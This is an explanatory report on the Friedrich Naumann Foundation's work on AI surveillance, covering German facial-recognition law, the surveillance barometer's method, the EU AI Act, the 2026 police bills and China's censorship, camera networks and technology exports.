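# The Friedrich Naumann Foundation on AI surveillance and digital authoritarianism

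## What the foundation is and how it works on AI

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation for Freedom (Friedrich-Naumann-Stiftung für die Freiheit) is a German political foundation based in Potsdam. It is close to Germany's liberal party, the Free Democratic Party (FDP), and is funded almost entirely by public money. It publishes and campaigns on many subjects, including digital authoritarianism, a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control people at home or abroad. It also opposes the growth of state surveillance in Germany. At the same time, German liberals want light rules for the companies that build and sell AI. Whether that is compatible with opposing surveillance depends partly on who holds each position, because the foundation, the authors it pays and the party do not always agree.

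### Legal form, money and party

Each of the larger German parties has an affiliated foundation (*parteinahe Stiftung*) that runs seminars, awards scholarships, keeps archives, funds research and maintains offices abroad. Most of the foundations' income comes from the federal budget. Each foundation must be independent of its party in law and in fact, a condition the Federal Constitutional Court set in 1986 when it accepted state grants to the foundations. In 2023 the court ruled that the funding also needed its own statute, after the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) had complained that its foundation received nothing. Parliament passed one later that year.

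Most of these bodies are registered associations that call themselves foundations, but the Naumann Foundation is a foundation under private law. Theodor Heuss, the first president of the Federal Republic, established it in 1958. Its trustees serve six-year terms and elect an honorary board of directors for four-year terms. The directors appoint the chief executive, a post Annett Witte has held since 2021, according to the foundation.

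The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's present chair is probably Steffen Saebisch, a former chief executive of the foundation and later a state secretary in the Federal Ministry of Finance. Recent reference entries name him as chair, but the foundation's *Foundation Bodies*, an official list from when Christian Lindner still led the FDP, has Karl-Heinz Paqué as chair and Saebisch among the trustees. Paqué, an economist and former FDP finance minister of the state of Saxony-Anhalt, was elected chair in March 2018, according to the foundation's profile of him. The board under Paqué took office that September, according to the foundation's account of its governing bodies, and he was still chair when the foundation announced its reorganisation in 2025.

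That list also gives a fair picture of the foundation's link to the FDP. The trustees included Lindner, the party's honorary chairman, Hermann Otto Solms, and the head of its Hesse branch, Bettina Stark-Watzinger. They also included a manager from the trade association of the electrical and digital industry, a vice-president of the Federal Network Agency and Airbnb's public-policy head for Central and Eastern Europe. The link has outlasted the party's time in parliament. In September 2026 the foundation announced in *Das iranische Volk erhält den Freiheitspreis 2026 der Friedrich-Naumann-Stiftung* that the FDP's foreign-policy spokesman, Bijan Djir-Sarai, would give the speech honouring the winners of its Freedom Prize. The two are still separate bodies, so the foundation is not bound by votes of the FDP's party congress, nor the party by the foundation's papers.

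Public money covers about 99 per cent of the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's planned budget for 2025, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025). Of the €88.3 million total, the federal government supplies €86.1 million and the German states €1.3 million. International work takes the largest share of the spending, €38.0 million. Publicity, research and archives receive €2.8 million, though the offices abroad also publish studies. At the end of 2024 the foundation had 281 employees, 44 of them posted abroad. The report also gives a figure of more than 500 people in over 60 countries, which presumably includes local staff. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, its Social Democratic counterpart, is much bigger. It put its 2025 budget at €204 million and its workforce at 1,369.

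The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's lump-sum grants for political education come through the budget of the Federal Interior Ministry, which also drafts federal police law. This is awkward for a critic of state surveillance. In its note of thanks to donors, the foundation writes that only a larger private share of funding would make its work more independent of public grants. It expected €3,000 in donations for 2025.

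Because the foundation relies on public money, its budget also depends on the party's election results. The FDP lost all its seats in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in February 2025. In *From Educational Organization to Campaign Platform*, the foundation's leadership announced that its share of the federal allocation would fall from 12.01 to 8.4 per cent in January 2026. It attributed the cut to the FDP's result and the expected entry of the AfD's foundation into the funding. The foundation would have to save about €25 million a year, more than a quarter of its 2025 budget. The Theodor Heuss Academy in Gummersbach, its main venue for seminars, was to close at the end of 2025, along with several offices abroad. The leadership now wants a "campaign platform" with three core topics: the social market economy, liberal democracy and geopolitical competition between systems. AI surveillance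 is not a core topic, but it could fall under either of the last two.

### The offices that work on AI

In Germany, the foundation divides its AI work among staff for civil rights and digital policy, its think tank (the Liberales Institut), and a department for global issues. Their best-known ally on the board has been its deputy chair, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, who resigned as federal justice minister in 1996 over a plan to let the police bug private homes. The German side paid for the surveillance barometer, a method for measuring the total burden of state surveillance.

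Much of the German output on AI, however, concerns elections and public debate. In 2024 Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger and the author Nicolai Horn presented a study called *Demokratie und KI* at re:publica, a large digital-policy festival in Berlin. It collects 30 cases from around the world in which AI has helped democratic institutions, and discusses the risks and what is needed besides the technology. The foundation also published a series with the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, on generative AI in the elections of Mexico, South Africa and India. Its findings were more negative: AI can amplify false information and political polarisation, and campaigns had already used it for deepfakes and targeted manipulation.

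Surveillance comes up in the annual report mainly as a matter of press freedom and human rights. The foundation marked European Data Protection Day 2024 with a screening of *Total Trust*, a film about big data and AI under authoritarian rule. It also commissioned *Watching the Watchdogs*, a report by the International Press Institute on the use of spyware against journalists in Europe. The institute's Scott Griffen pointed out at the Frankfurt Book Fair that October that European states had also used programs such as Pegasus and Predator, which turn a phone into a listening device.

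The foundation has set up five "expertise hubs" abroad, two of which matter for this report. It describes them as a way to work across regions on questions of global relevance, including digital policy and human rights.

The Global Innovation Hub is in Taipei, Taiwan. Its main contribution on surveillance is a long analysis of Chinese internet control by Charles Mok, a former member of Hong Kong's legislature. On a more hopeful note, the hub also works with vTaiwan, a project that uses online discussion to involve citizens in drafting policy. Make.org, a European platform for civic participation, listed vTaiwan among the 100 most important AI initiatives for democracy. In April 2025 the foundation listed offices in Taipei, Seoul, Hanoi and other Asian capitals, but none in mainland China or Hong Kong. It therefore studies China from outside, relying on exiles, published documents and technical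 research.

The Human Rights Hub opened in Geneva in July 2024 and brings activists and civil-society groups together with the United Nations bodies in the city. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, the hub's work on AI covers governance and AI's effect on democracy and the rule of law. The foundation's *Human Rights Hub* page includes a report on the three conferences on AI and internet governance that drew 12,000 participants to Geneva in July 2026, a piece on AI in the courts, and a study of how Russia and Belarus pursue dissidents who have fled to neighbouring countries. The hub also planned a session with the UN human rights office on digital tools for monitoring human rights, which are meant to help others monitor governments using the same class of technology that governments use to watch people.

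### The premise behind the work

The foundation's leaders state their principles most plainly in the forewords to the annual report. Ludwig Theodor Heuss, who chairs the trustees, asks for "a state that protects but does not patronise" (the German verb is *bevormunden*, to treat someone as a ward). He adds that freedom has less to do with a smaller state than with better conditions for personal responsibility and taking part in society. This position is milder than calling for a minimal state, since it allows for police, courts and even regulators, as long as they do not take over decisions that belong to the individual.

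The foundation writes more warmly about markets. Paqué writes of an "unshakeable faith in the power of the free market" and counts market mechanisms and technological innovation among the sources of lasting prosperity. The piece on AI in the courts is similarly positive about technology. It argues that justice systems already use AI, so the open question is how they should use it, and that with the right tools and oversight AI can make them faster and easier to access.

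Under these statements, a government must justify any new power it wants over the individual, while a company with a new product starts with some trust. Liberals make this distinction because a state can search, arrest and punish people, who cannot opt out of its authority as they can stop using a company's product. The distinction is harder to maintain when the state buys its surveillance tools from private firms. The panel in Frankfurt faced this problem. It called for a strict ban on high-risk technologies that endanger fundamental rights, above all press freedom, and such a ban would affect spyware vendors as well as the agencies that use their products. Liberals disagree about how far such rules should apply to companies in general.

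### Whose opinion a publication gives

Many of the foundation's reports are written by outside authors and carry a notice about this. According to the notice in the imprint of Mok (2023), in *The Great Firewall*, the views are those of the authors and do not necessarily reflect the foundation's. A second notice forbids parties and campaign workers to use the publication for election advertising.

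A commissioned report shows what the foundation chose to pay for and publish. It is evidence of the foundation's interests and some evidence of its sympathies, since a liberal foundation is unlikely to commission a defence of censorship. It is weaker evidence of the foundation's position than a board statement or press release, and it does not show that the foundation agrees with every recommendation. If Mok calls for a particular policy toward Chinese suppliers, that is Mok's recommendation unless the foundation repeats it in its own name.

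Some material only partly reflects the foundation's own position. In December 2025 the Friedrich Naumann Foundation introduced a study of Chinese repression in Germany on its website by saying that the study "warns" of the danger. That wording shows that the foundation took the threat seriously, but the study's detailed claims are its author's. A demand from a panel that the foundation hosts, such as the Frankfurt panel's call for a ban on high-risk technologies, is weaker evidence of the foundation's position, even when the annual report repeats it with evident approval.

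The FDP states its positions through its congresses, election programmes and politicians. The European Liberal Forum is the political foundation attached to Europe's liberal party, ALDE, and the Naumann Foundation is a member of the Forum. Neither FDP motions nor Forum papers are statements by the Naumann Foundation.

### Remote biometric identification and the AI Act

The legal term "remote biometric identification" recurs in nearly every German argument about AI surveillance. It means identifying people at a distance, usually by face, without their active involvement. A camera captures a face, software turns the image into a set of numbers, and the system compares those numbers with the entries in a database and returns the closest matches. At an automatic passport gate, by contrast, a traveller steps up and the machine compares one face with one document. In live ("real-time") identification,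 the comparison happens at once or nearly so, for example while people walk through a railway station. In retrospective identification, which EU law calls "post-remote", the police search recordings or photographs afterwards. Live identification scans everyone who passes and lets officers stop a person on the spot. A retrospective search can start from a single suspect's picture, but it can also reconstruct somebody's movements over weeks if the recordings go back that far.

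The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few of them. The banned practices include social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treats them badly in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did. The Act also bans police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except to search for certain victims and missing persons, to prevent imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must pass a law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Makers of high-risk systems, for instance in hiring, credit, migration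 and policing, must manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. Retrospective identification also counts as high-risk, and police may use it only under certain conditions, including a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document them and publish a summary of the training data, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

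## State surveillance in Germany: facial recognition and the attempt to measure the total burden

### Facial recognition, dropped in 2020 and adopted in 2026

In January 2020 the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, removed automated facial recognition from a draft law for the federal police, who are responsible for railway stations, airports and borders. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, then the foundation's deputy chair, said that late insight was better than none. She wanted to stop the German states from introducing the technology anyway through their own police laws. She said the only logical consequence was a "comprehensive and rigorous" ban on intelligent video surveillance.

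Her main reason was that facial recognition reverses the burden of proof in public places. An officer normally needs some ground for checking a person's identity, but a camera that compares every face with a list checks everyone first and looks for grounds afterwards. She also said the technology intrudes deeply into privacy and invites misuse, and noted that San Francisco had banned it for its own authorities. The burden-of-proof argument is the strongest, because even a system that never made a mistake would still check every passer-by. Misuse is a weaker ground for a complete ban, since a legislature could instead require short watch lists and court approval.

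An FDP article, *Mehr Überwachung führt nicht zu mehr Sicherheit* (2020), included the remarks by the foundation's deputy chair alongside those of party politicians. Konstantin Kuhle, an FDP member of the Bundestag, said that Germany must not use the method. He was referring to the American app Clearview, and called identifying strangers from publicly available photographs a dramatic attack on privacy. His colleague Stephan Thomae wanted more police officers and better equipment instead. The deputy chair and the party agreed at that point.

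The FDP's record in government is less clear. In 2021 it formed a coalition with the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens, and their agreement promised to rule out biometric recognition in public places. In the AI Act negotiations, however, the German government argued for allowing it in part, according to article summaries that the digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org collects under *Remote Biometric Identification*. The final Act contains exceptions. The FDP shared responsibility for the government's position, though that position does not show what its ministers said in cabinet.

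In autumn 2024 the same government proposed new digital powers for the police as part of a "security package". According to *Rechtsstaat stärken, Grundrechte schützen*, a Green motion by von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues (2026), the coalition's members of parliament rewrote the bills. The interior ministry would have had to issue a regulation setting out how the police could use the powers lawfully before they could use them. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, then rejected the laws because they did not go far enough. The Greens have an interest in presenting the rewrite favourably, but even on their account the FDP had moved from rejecting facial recognition outright to accepting new police powers under conditions.

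Live recognition returned after the FDP lost its seats. In July 2026 the Bundestag voted to let the federal police use it in situations of special danger at stations and other places in their charge (taz, *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026). Doubts followed about whether the 316 members needed for a majority had been present (Biometric Update, *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*). The Bundestag voted again on 25 September, this time with the required majority (n-tv, *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026), and the Bundesrat agreed the same day (Rhein-Zeitung, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, 2026).

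The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, defended the law by appealing to freedom. In a speech published by the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026), he called stations and airports the "axes of freedom" of German society and said that freedom without mobility was unimaginable. For Dobrindt, people are free in a station when they can travel safely, whereas Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger's argument rests on the idea that they are free when nobody checks who they are without a reason. Evidence about how many dangerous people the cameras catch would help to judge Dobrindt's claim but would not settle Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger's.

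### Why the court wanted a total

A ban on one technology does not limit surveillance of phone records, bank accounts or passenger lists. A general surveillance account is meant to cover these as well, by requiring lawmakers to judge each new power together with all existing ones. The idea goes back to a 2010 ruling of the Federal Constitutional Court on a law that required telephone and internet companies to store data on everyone's connections, regardless of suspicion, in case the police later needed it. The court accepted such storage in principle but struck down the rules as parliament had written them.

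The judges also held that the state must not record everything citizens do in exercising their freedoms. Once it keeps one large precautionary store of data, it therefore has "considerably less leeway" to create others, including those the EU requires. The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel developed this remark into a demand for a running total of surveillance, which he called the *Überwachungs-Gesamtrechnung*. Under this approach, a power that seems tolerable alone could be too much when added to the others. However, the court did not specify how to measure the total or set a limit on it.

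The FDP took up the idea in the Bundestag with a motion for a general surveillance account (printed paper 19/23695). At the committee hearing in February 2021, the legal expert Marcus Löffelmann described the existing rules on access to data as incoherent, partly contradictory and impractical.

From 2020 the foundation funded the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg to turn the legal argument into a measurement. It published the resulting model, the surveillance barometer, in *Überwachungsbarometer für Deutschland* (Poscher, Kilchling and Landerer, 2022). The researchers designed it to compare years, states and authorities, so that a government with rising figures would have to justify them. They did not try to calculate how much surveillance the constitution permits, because they doubted that scholarship alone could set such a limit.

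### How the barometer works

Poscher and colleagues start with a list of 14 broad categories of data that authorities can obtain, including telephone records, bank data, travel data and recordings from inside homes. For each category, they work out which authority may obtain the data, under which law and on what conditions. Prosecutors and an intelligence service may obtain the same phone records through different legal routes, and the model treats each route separately.

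They then look for figures on how often authorities use each route, and score its severity. The 2022 model scores severity on 16 criteria, all drawn from the Constitutional Court's case law, including whether a measure is secret, how long it lasts and whether a judge must approve it. It combines severity and frequency into an index value for each route, and these values can be added up for a type of data, a state or the whole country. One inspiration was the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index, which also gives different harms different weights and makes no finding about whether they are legal.

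The 2022 model leaves out video surveillance. The authors explain that private owners or local councils run most cameras, and that operators usually delete the recordings within 48 hours. The authors also consider filming a minor intrusion as long as nobody processes the pictures further. Facial recognition is such further processing, so the measurement that the foundation paid for did not cover the technology that its deputy chair had wanted to ban two years earlier.

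An early version of the calculation appears on slides from 2021 by Poscher, Kilchling and Landerer, in *Überwachungsbarometer*. It covers two powers in criminal investigations. Interception lets investigators follow the content of calls and messages, and scores 3. Traffic data, which record who contacted whom, when and from where, score 1. The authors multiply each score by the number of orders in thousands and add the results:

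*index = 3 × interception orders (thousands) + 1 × traffic-data orders (thousands)*

| Year | Interception orders | Traffic-data orders | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 16,463 | 13,904 | 17 × 3 + 14 | 65 |
| 2012 | 23,061 | 17,599 | 24 × 3 + 18 | 90 |
| 2015 | 22,590 | 27,164 | 23 × 3 + 28 | 97 |
| 2019 | 18,225 | 27,405 | 19 × 3 + 28 | 85 |

The chart apparently uses figures that were all rounded up to the next thousand, since this reproduces every value on it. It ends in 2018 with an index of 84, and the value for 2019 follows from the same formula.

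Between 2008 and 2019 the index rose by 20 points, 14 from traffic data and 6 from interception. Interception orders increased by 11 per cent and traffic data orders by 97 per cent. Without rounding, the index rises from 63.3 to 82.1, and traffic data still account for more than 70 per cent of the increase.

The 2022 model offers some reasons. People moved from ordinary calls to encrypted messengers, which are hard to intercept. In many cases investigators also saw no need for a wiretap, which takes far more staff than a request for connection data. Some of the growth may therefore come from a milder measure replacing a harsher one, and some from separate requests for data that the police used to collect along with the wiretap. The index also counts orders, not people, so a request for every phone near a crime scene counts the same as a request about one suspect.

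Telephone data are a small part of total surveillance. The same slides show that covert queries of basic bank-account data rose from 72,611 in 2005 to 939,488 in 2018. The police made only 9 per cent of the 2018 queries, while a mixed group of other authorities and court bailiffs made 64 per cent.

### Who decides what counts as severe

Scoring a wiretap as three times as bad as a request for traffic data is a value judgement, not a statistical finding, and it can determine the result. On the slides' figures, the index falls from 90 in 2012 to 85 in 2019. If both measures scored 1, it would rise from 42 to 47. If wiretaps scored 2 and traffic data requests 1, it would be 66 in both years. A minister and a critic of surveillance could therefore truthfully report opposite trends from the same official statistics.

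The Max Planck team replies in *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model for the Regular Monitoring* that courts already make such judgements intuitively. In the 2010 case, the majority called data retention a "particularly serious" interference with fundamental rights, while one dissenting judge considered it less serious and another thought it minor. With fixed criteria and published weights, anyone can at least see where a disagreement lies and repeat the calculation.

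The current version of the model, published in 2026, has 18 criteria. Nine describe the basic severity of a measure and nine describe safeguards. The researchers score each on a scale from 1 to 10 and give it a weight. How private the information is has a weight of 10 out of a total of 31 for basic severity, while secrecy has only 3. Safeguards then reduce the severity score slightly:

*intensity = S − S × 0.15 × M/10*

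S is severity and M is the strength of the safeguards. A measure with a severity of 7 has an intensity of 6.16 if its safeguards are strong (8) and 6.79 if they are weak (2). The team capped the reduction at 15 per cent, even for perfect safeguards, so that a secret search of someone's computer would not score as low as a routine subscriber query just because more rules govern it. A police chief might answer that a judge's approval should lower the score by more than that.

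The researchers would then multiply intensity by frequency, each scored from 1 to 10, to get a score between 1 and 100. The frequency scale is logarithmic, which keeps mass queries from obscuring rare but drastic measures. Doubling the number of mass queries would therefore raise the score much less than it would have raised the 2021 index.

The reply succeeds against the view that the courts' labels are more objective, but it does not show that the chosen weights are right. The team calls the case law selective and arbitrary, yet takes its criteria from those rulings. Publishing the results under several sets of weights would answer the objection better than publishing a single number.

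### The official study and the missing figures

The 2021 coalition had also promised an official general surveillance account. In early 2024 the justice and interior ministries contracted the same Freiburg institute to produce it, so a method first funded by the foundation became a government project. The results came out in May 2025. According to the Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025), the team assessed more than 3,200 legal powers and placed most in a broad middle range of severity.

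The researchers could not measure how often authorities use these powers because most authorities had no reliable statistics. The intelligence services supplied nothing and cited secrecy, according to heise online's *Monitoring*. Police computer systems do not normally require officers to enter the legal basis for a measure, and many records exist only on paper. Since 2021, however, police in Saarland have had to name the legal basis when they apply for a measure.

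Some figures did exist. In 2022, airlines sent the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) more than 424 million pieces of passenger data, the most frequent state intrusion of all according to the study. Even where figures exist, the count can be wrong. The study treated a query about an internet address as a query about one connection, but heise online pointed out that many users can share one address.

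The official study has no figures on how often surveillance powers are used, so it covers only half of what the barometer was meant to measure. It can show what the law allows, but not whether Germans live under more surveillance than they did ten years ago. The project leader, Ralf Poscher, concluded that public debate can easily overstate the risks as well as understate them. Secret online searches of computers, for instance, cause great concern although the police rarely carry them out. His conclusion suggests that the foundation's early funding did not commit the researchers to an alarming result.

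### The bills of April 2026

The governing parties' 2025 coalition agreement contained no plan to continue the account. On 29 April 2026, their government proposed new powers in three bills, one for the federal police authorities, one on international terrorism and one on criminal procedure.

The first is the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026). The bill would let the BKA collect publicly available pictures from the internet and automatically compare the faces in them with a photograph of an unknown suspect. The BKA could do this only if specific facts point to a serious crime, past or expected, and other methods would be hopeless or much more difficult. The bill forbids comparison with live images and requires the BKA to promptly delete data that yield no lead. Police could also use these searches to identify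 or find people who are not suspects, such as witnesses.

The BKA could ask another body in the EU, including a private company, to make the comparison if it could not reasonably do so itself. It would need a national-security reason to ask a body outside the EU, and only then would this provision require a court order.

The second power is automated data analysis. Software would merge police data from separate systems and look for links between people, places and events. The BKA's president, a deputy or a staff member with a judge's legal training could order the analysis without court approval. The bill prohibits connecting the software directly to internet services, and it prohibits decisions that harm someone if they are based on the software alone. The BKA could also use personal data to train AI systems and pass the data to companies for that purpose.

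The government cites terrorism, organised crime, attacks by lone offenders and sabotage that has caused long power cuts. It argues that investigators already hold lawfully collected data but cannot work through the growing volume by hand, especially during an attack. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026) adds that criminal procedure law has so far contained no explicit basis for internet matching.

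Civil-society groups had criticised the ministries' drafts before the cabinet approved them. *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“* (Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the powers violate EU law and minimum constitutional standards. It calls on the government to withdraw the drafts and ban biometric mass recognition by public and private bodies. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a civil-rights organisation, called the criminal-procedure draft largely unconstitutional.

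The hardest objection for the government to answer rests on the AI Act's ban on AI systems that build face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. According to an expert opinion for AlgorithmWatch, which von Notz and colleagues cite, nobody can make internet pictures searchable by face without such a database. If that is right, prompt deletion after each search does not help, because the police would still have to build the forbidden database or turn to a company that already has one. The Greens fear that this means PimEyes or Clearview AI. A search limited to a few websites might avoid the problem, but it would find far fewer people.

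The debate over data analysis is often about Palantir, an American company that sells such software. According to the Green motion, the Bundestag asked the government in 2024 to do without suppliers like Palantir. The 2026 bill neither requires nor rules out any particular product. It forbids the BKA to send personal data to outside bodies for the analysis, which partly addresses the worry about losing control of the data. The police could still come to depend on one foreign supplier, and courts might struggle to establish how its software had linked one person to another. The Greens accept that automated analysis can be valuable in large investigations, but want to test how it can work lawfully before parliament grants the power to use it.

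The bills had their first reading in July, when opponents presented a petition with more than 167,000 signatures (Baack, 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*). The interior committee heard experts on 21 September. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, emphasised those who considered the bills unconstitutional, while the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) recorded views ranging from approval to complete rejection. A committee paper for the Bundesrat (2026) recommended going further and also asking for live biometric identification by the BKA.

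Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger's 2020 demand would rule out the new cameras at stations, but it does not show what the foundation thinks of internet matching or data analysis. Nor does the FDP's 2024 compromise, because it was the party's and not the foundation's. The research that the foundation funded suggests judging the bills by how much they would add to existing surveillance. Both new powers require the BKA to log each step and the person it is looking for. If the BKA published totals from those logs, they could supply the figures on use that the Freiburg researchers lacked.

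## China: censorship, camera networks, social credit and exported technology

Mok wrote the foundation's main publication on China in 2023 for the hub in Taipei. Its English title is *The Everything, Everywhere Censorship of China*, and it describes a state without the checks that exist in Germany, where critics of a new police power can testify against it in parliament and challenge it in court. Most of it is about the internet, and AI is one tool among several. Mok argues that the Chinese government began by filtering foreign websites and turned the filter into a system of laws, technology and obedient companies. It then used that system to collect data, and now exports parts of it.

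Charles Mok co-founded HKNet, one of Hong Kong's first internet providers, in 1994 and represented the IT sector in the city's legislature from 2012 to 2020. He was a visiting scholar at Stanford University when he wrote the report, and its centre on democracy and development, CDDRL, later listed him as a research scholar. He was also on the board of the Internet Society, a non-profit that opposes some of the Chinese proposals he criticises. He knows the industry well but is not a neutral observer. He draws his evidence from press investigations, academic studies and published laws, and made no measurements of his own.

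### From a filter to a system

The Chinese state owns the country's main internet cables and every route abroad. At first, foreign traffic passed through only three gateways, in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where the authorities could inspect and block it. The Ministry of Public Security started building the Great Firewall in 1998 as part of a larger policing project called Golden Shield. By 2003 the filter was fully operational, checking web addresses and searching the data itself for banned words.

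The firewall has never blocked everything, and Mok doubts that anyone meant it to. He cites a 2010 Harvard study that found that at most 3 per cent of users in heavily filtered countries used tools to get round the blocks. Slow pages and error messages are enough to send most people to an approved Chinese alternative. Mok relies on the work of the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who calls this censorship by friction. Governments can also distract people with large amounts of other content, or frighten them with punishment. Mok thinks that China has relied more on fear since Xi Jinping took power.

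Fear of punishment deters people from writing something only if the police can identify them. Internet cafés began registering customers under their real names in 2003, and in December 2012 China's legislature required real-name registration for telephone and online services. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 obliged network operators to store their data in China and give it to the security authorities on request.

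With social media, unwanted content now came from inside the country, and the government made the platforms responsible for removing it. In 2017 Weibo, which resembles Twitter, publicly recruited 1,000 users to report forbidden posts. Leaked documents from another platform, Xiaohongshu, showed that its moderators had found 546 nicknames for Xi within two months.

Only large companies could afford this much moderation. Fanfou, China's first service of this kind, lacked the money for enough moderators and went offline for about a year after the 2009 riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Sina Weibo eventually took over the market. Mok believes this suited the government because a few favoured companies were easier to control than many small ones. This market concentration also left an enormous amount of personal data with a few companies. WeChat, which combines messages, payments and public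 services, had 1.26 billion active users in early 2022.

Foreign companies helped too. Cisco sold China thousands of routers, and its engineers reportedly helped configure them to detect "subversive" keywords. Yahoo gave the police information about the email account of the journalist Shi Tao, who then received a ten-year prison sentence. Apple moved its Chinese customers' cloud data to a centre run by a state-owned partner, from which the authorities can request it directly. Mok attributes this to the companies' desire for access to the market, which suggests that voluntary promises are a weak safeguard when the market is big enough.

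Companies sometimes refused to help with censorship. In 2009 the government ordered computer makers to install a filtering program called Green Dam on every new machine. Several Asian brands complied, while Hewlett-Packard and Dell resisted. The program had many faults, and the government withdrew the order for privately sold computers within months. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and lost its search business in China. It later developed a censored search engine for a possible return, but dropped the project after its staff and American politicians protested.

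### Cameras, city brains and health codes

China's "city brains" began as a way to manage traffic. The e-commerce company Alibaba built the first in Hangzhou, combining cameras and other sensors with AI software that helps the city control road traffic and public transport in real time. Alibaba says the system cut congestion by 15 per cent, and by the end of 2019 the company had reportedly taken it to more than 20 other cities. Mok does not dispute that such systems can be useful, but he is concerned that city authorities also use the technology to watch people, and that no independent body can stop them.

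SkyNet was built for surveillance from the start. It connects cameras in stations, shopping centres, cinemas and other public places, and uses facial recognition to look for people. This is live remote biometric identification, which German law now allows the federal police to use only in situations of special danger. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) quotes a 2017 Chinese magazine article that likened 50,000 cameras to "50,000 sleepless police officers".

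In 2017 the police in Guiyang, in south-west China, let the BBC reporter John Sudworth test their system. They registered him as a suspect, and he set off on foot for the railway station. According to Mok, they caught him within seven minutes. The state newspaper *China Daily* reported the result proudly and quoted Sudworth as saying that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to fear, but in the BBC's video he asked a police officer whether this was true.

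The test shows that the police in one city could recognise a known face and get officers to the right place quickly. The police had agreed to the test and knew whom to look for, so it was closer to a demonstration than an experiment. A test with one target also gives little evidence of how often the software flags the wrong person. If it wrongly flagged one passer-by in 10,000, a network scanning a million faces a day would produce 100 false alarms daily, but a seven-minute walk might produce none. The government benefits from the story even if the system normally performs worse, since people who expect to be caught are less likely to take risks.

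The protests against pandemic restrictions in late 2022 are better evidence because the searches that followed were real rather than staged for a reporter. According to press reports that Mok cites, the authorities used phone records, social media data and public surveillance systems to help trace and arrest many participants. It is unclear how much facial recognition contributed.

The pandemic health codes show most clearly how a government can reuse data for a new purpose. Local authorities built the codes into WeChat and the payment app AliPay, which already held users' real names and identity numbers. A green code let people into most public places, while yellow or red could mean isolation or quarantine. The apps drew on test results, public transport journeys, and location data from mobile phone companies. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, promised that the data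 would be used only to fight the pandemic.

In November 2021 a human rights lawyer's health code turned red after police failed to talk him out of visiting his mother in Beijing. The following year, customers of several rural banks in Henan province found their accounts frozen and their codes red. They could not take public transport, join protests or attend court hearings about their money. Infection is unlikely to explain why customers of particular banks got red codes, and the city of Zhengzhou later punished five officials over the affair. Mok calls it the largest case of possible misuse of the codes. Officials could do this without advanced AI because they could change entries in a database used to control who could move around.

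### Social credit without a national score

In June 2023 the foundation and the University of Bonn held an online discussion of China's social credit system, which Western accounts often describe as a single score for each citizen that rises and falls with behaviour. The organisers were more careful. In the announcement, CASSIS's *10 Jahre Sozialkredit-System in China* (2023), they asked whether the system was a "surveillance dystopia" or infrastructure for building trust, and wrote that calling it an all-embracing surveillance machine overlooked its many functions. The speakers included Katja Drinhausen of MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, and Zoe van Doren, who works on digital policy for the foundation.

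Researchers, including those at MERICS, have found no single national social credit score for individuals in China. The national system consists mostly of records and blacklists, many about companies. Chinese courts, for example, publish a list of people who can pay a court-ordered debt but don't. People on the list cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets. Some cities have tried giving residents points, but their rules differ.

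The question about trust was therefore reasonable, since a business's supplier might ignore court judgments or sell unsafe food. But blacklists can do serious harm even without a score, especially if officials can add people for political reasons or if the penalties have little to do with the offence.

Neither the announcement nor Mok's report claims that a national score exists. CASSIS describes a "recording and rating system" for individuals, officials, companies and other organisations, which is broad but not wrong. Mok hardly discusses the subject beyond listing social credit systems, in the plural, among the tools China could use in the pandemic. That blurs the distinction between social credit and health codes, since a red code was supposed to depend on infection risk, not on a person's credit record.

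### What China exports

The Digital Silk Road, which began in 2015, is China's programme of building and selling digital infrastructure abroad. It has no precise definition, and Mok says it works more as a brand for Chinese technology companies' foreign business, often with Chinese finance. Some experts see a master plan to spread China's political model. Others think demand from foreign governments drives the sales, and that Beijing mainly wants to help its companies and influence technical standards. Mok does not choose between these views and says China benefits either way. The difference matters to governments deciding how to respond to the sales, because if buyers are looking for such tools anyway, stopping one seller may only send them to another.

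Huawei is the main supplier of networks. Several African governments, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania, accepted Chinese state loans for networks that Huawei and its rival ZTE mostly built. American officials claimed in 2020 that Huawei could secretly enter networks it had supplied, but they gave no details and would not say whether they had seen it do so. Huawei denies the claim. Mok also worries that a supplier that helps design a network learns where its weak points are, even if it has no secret access.

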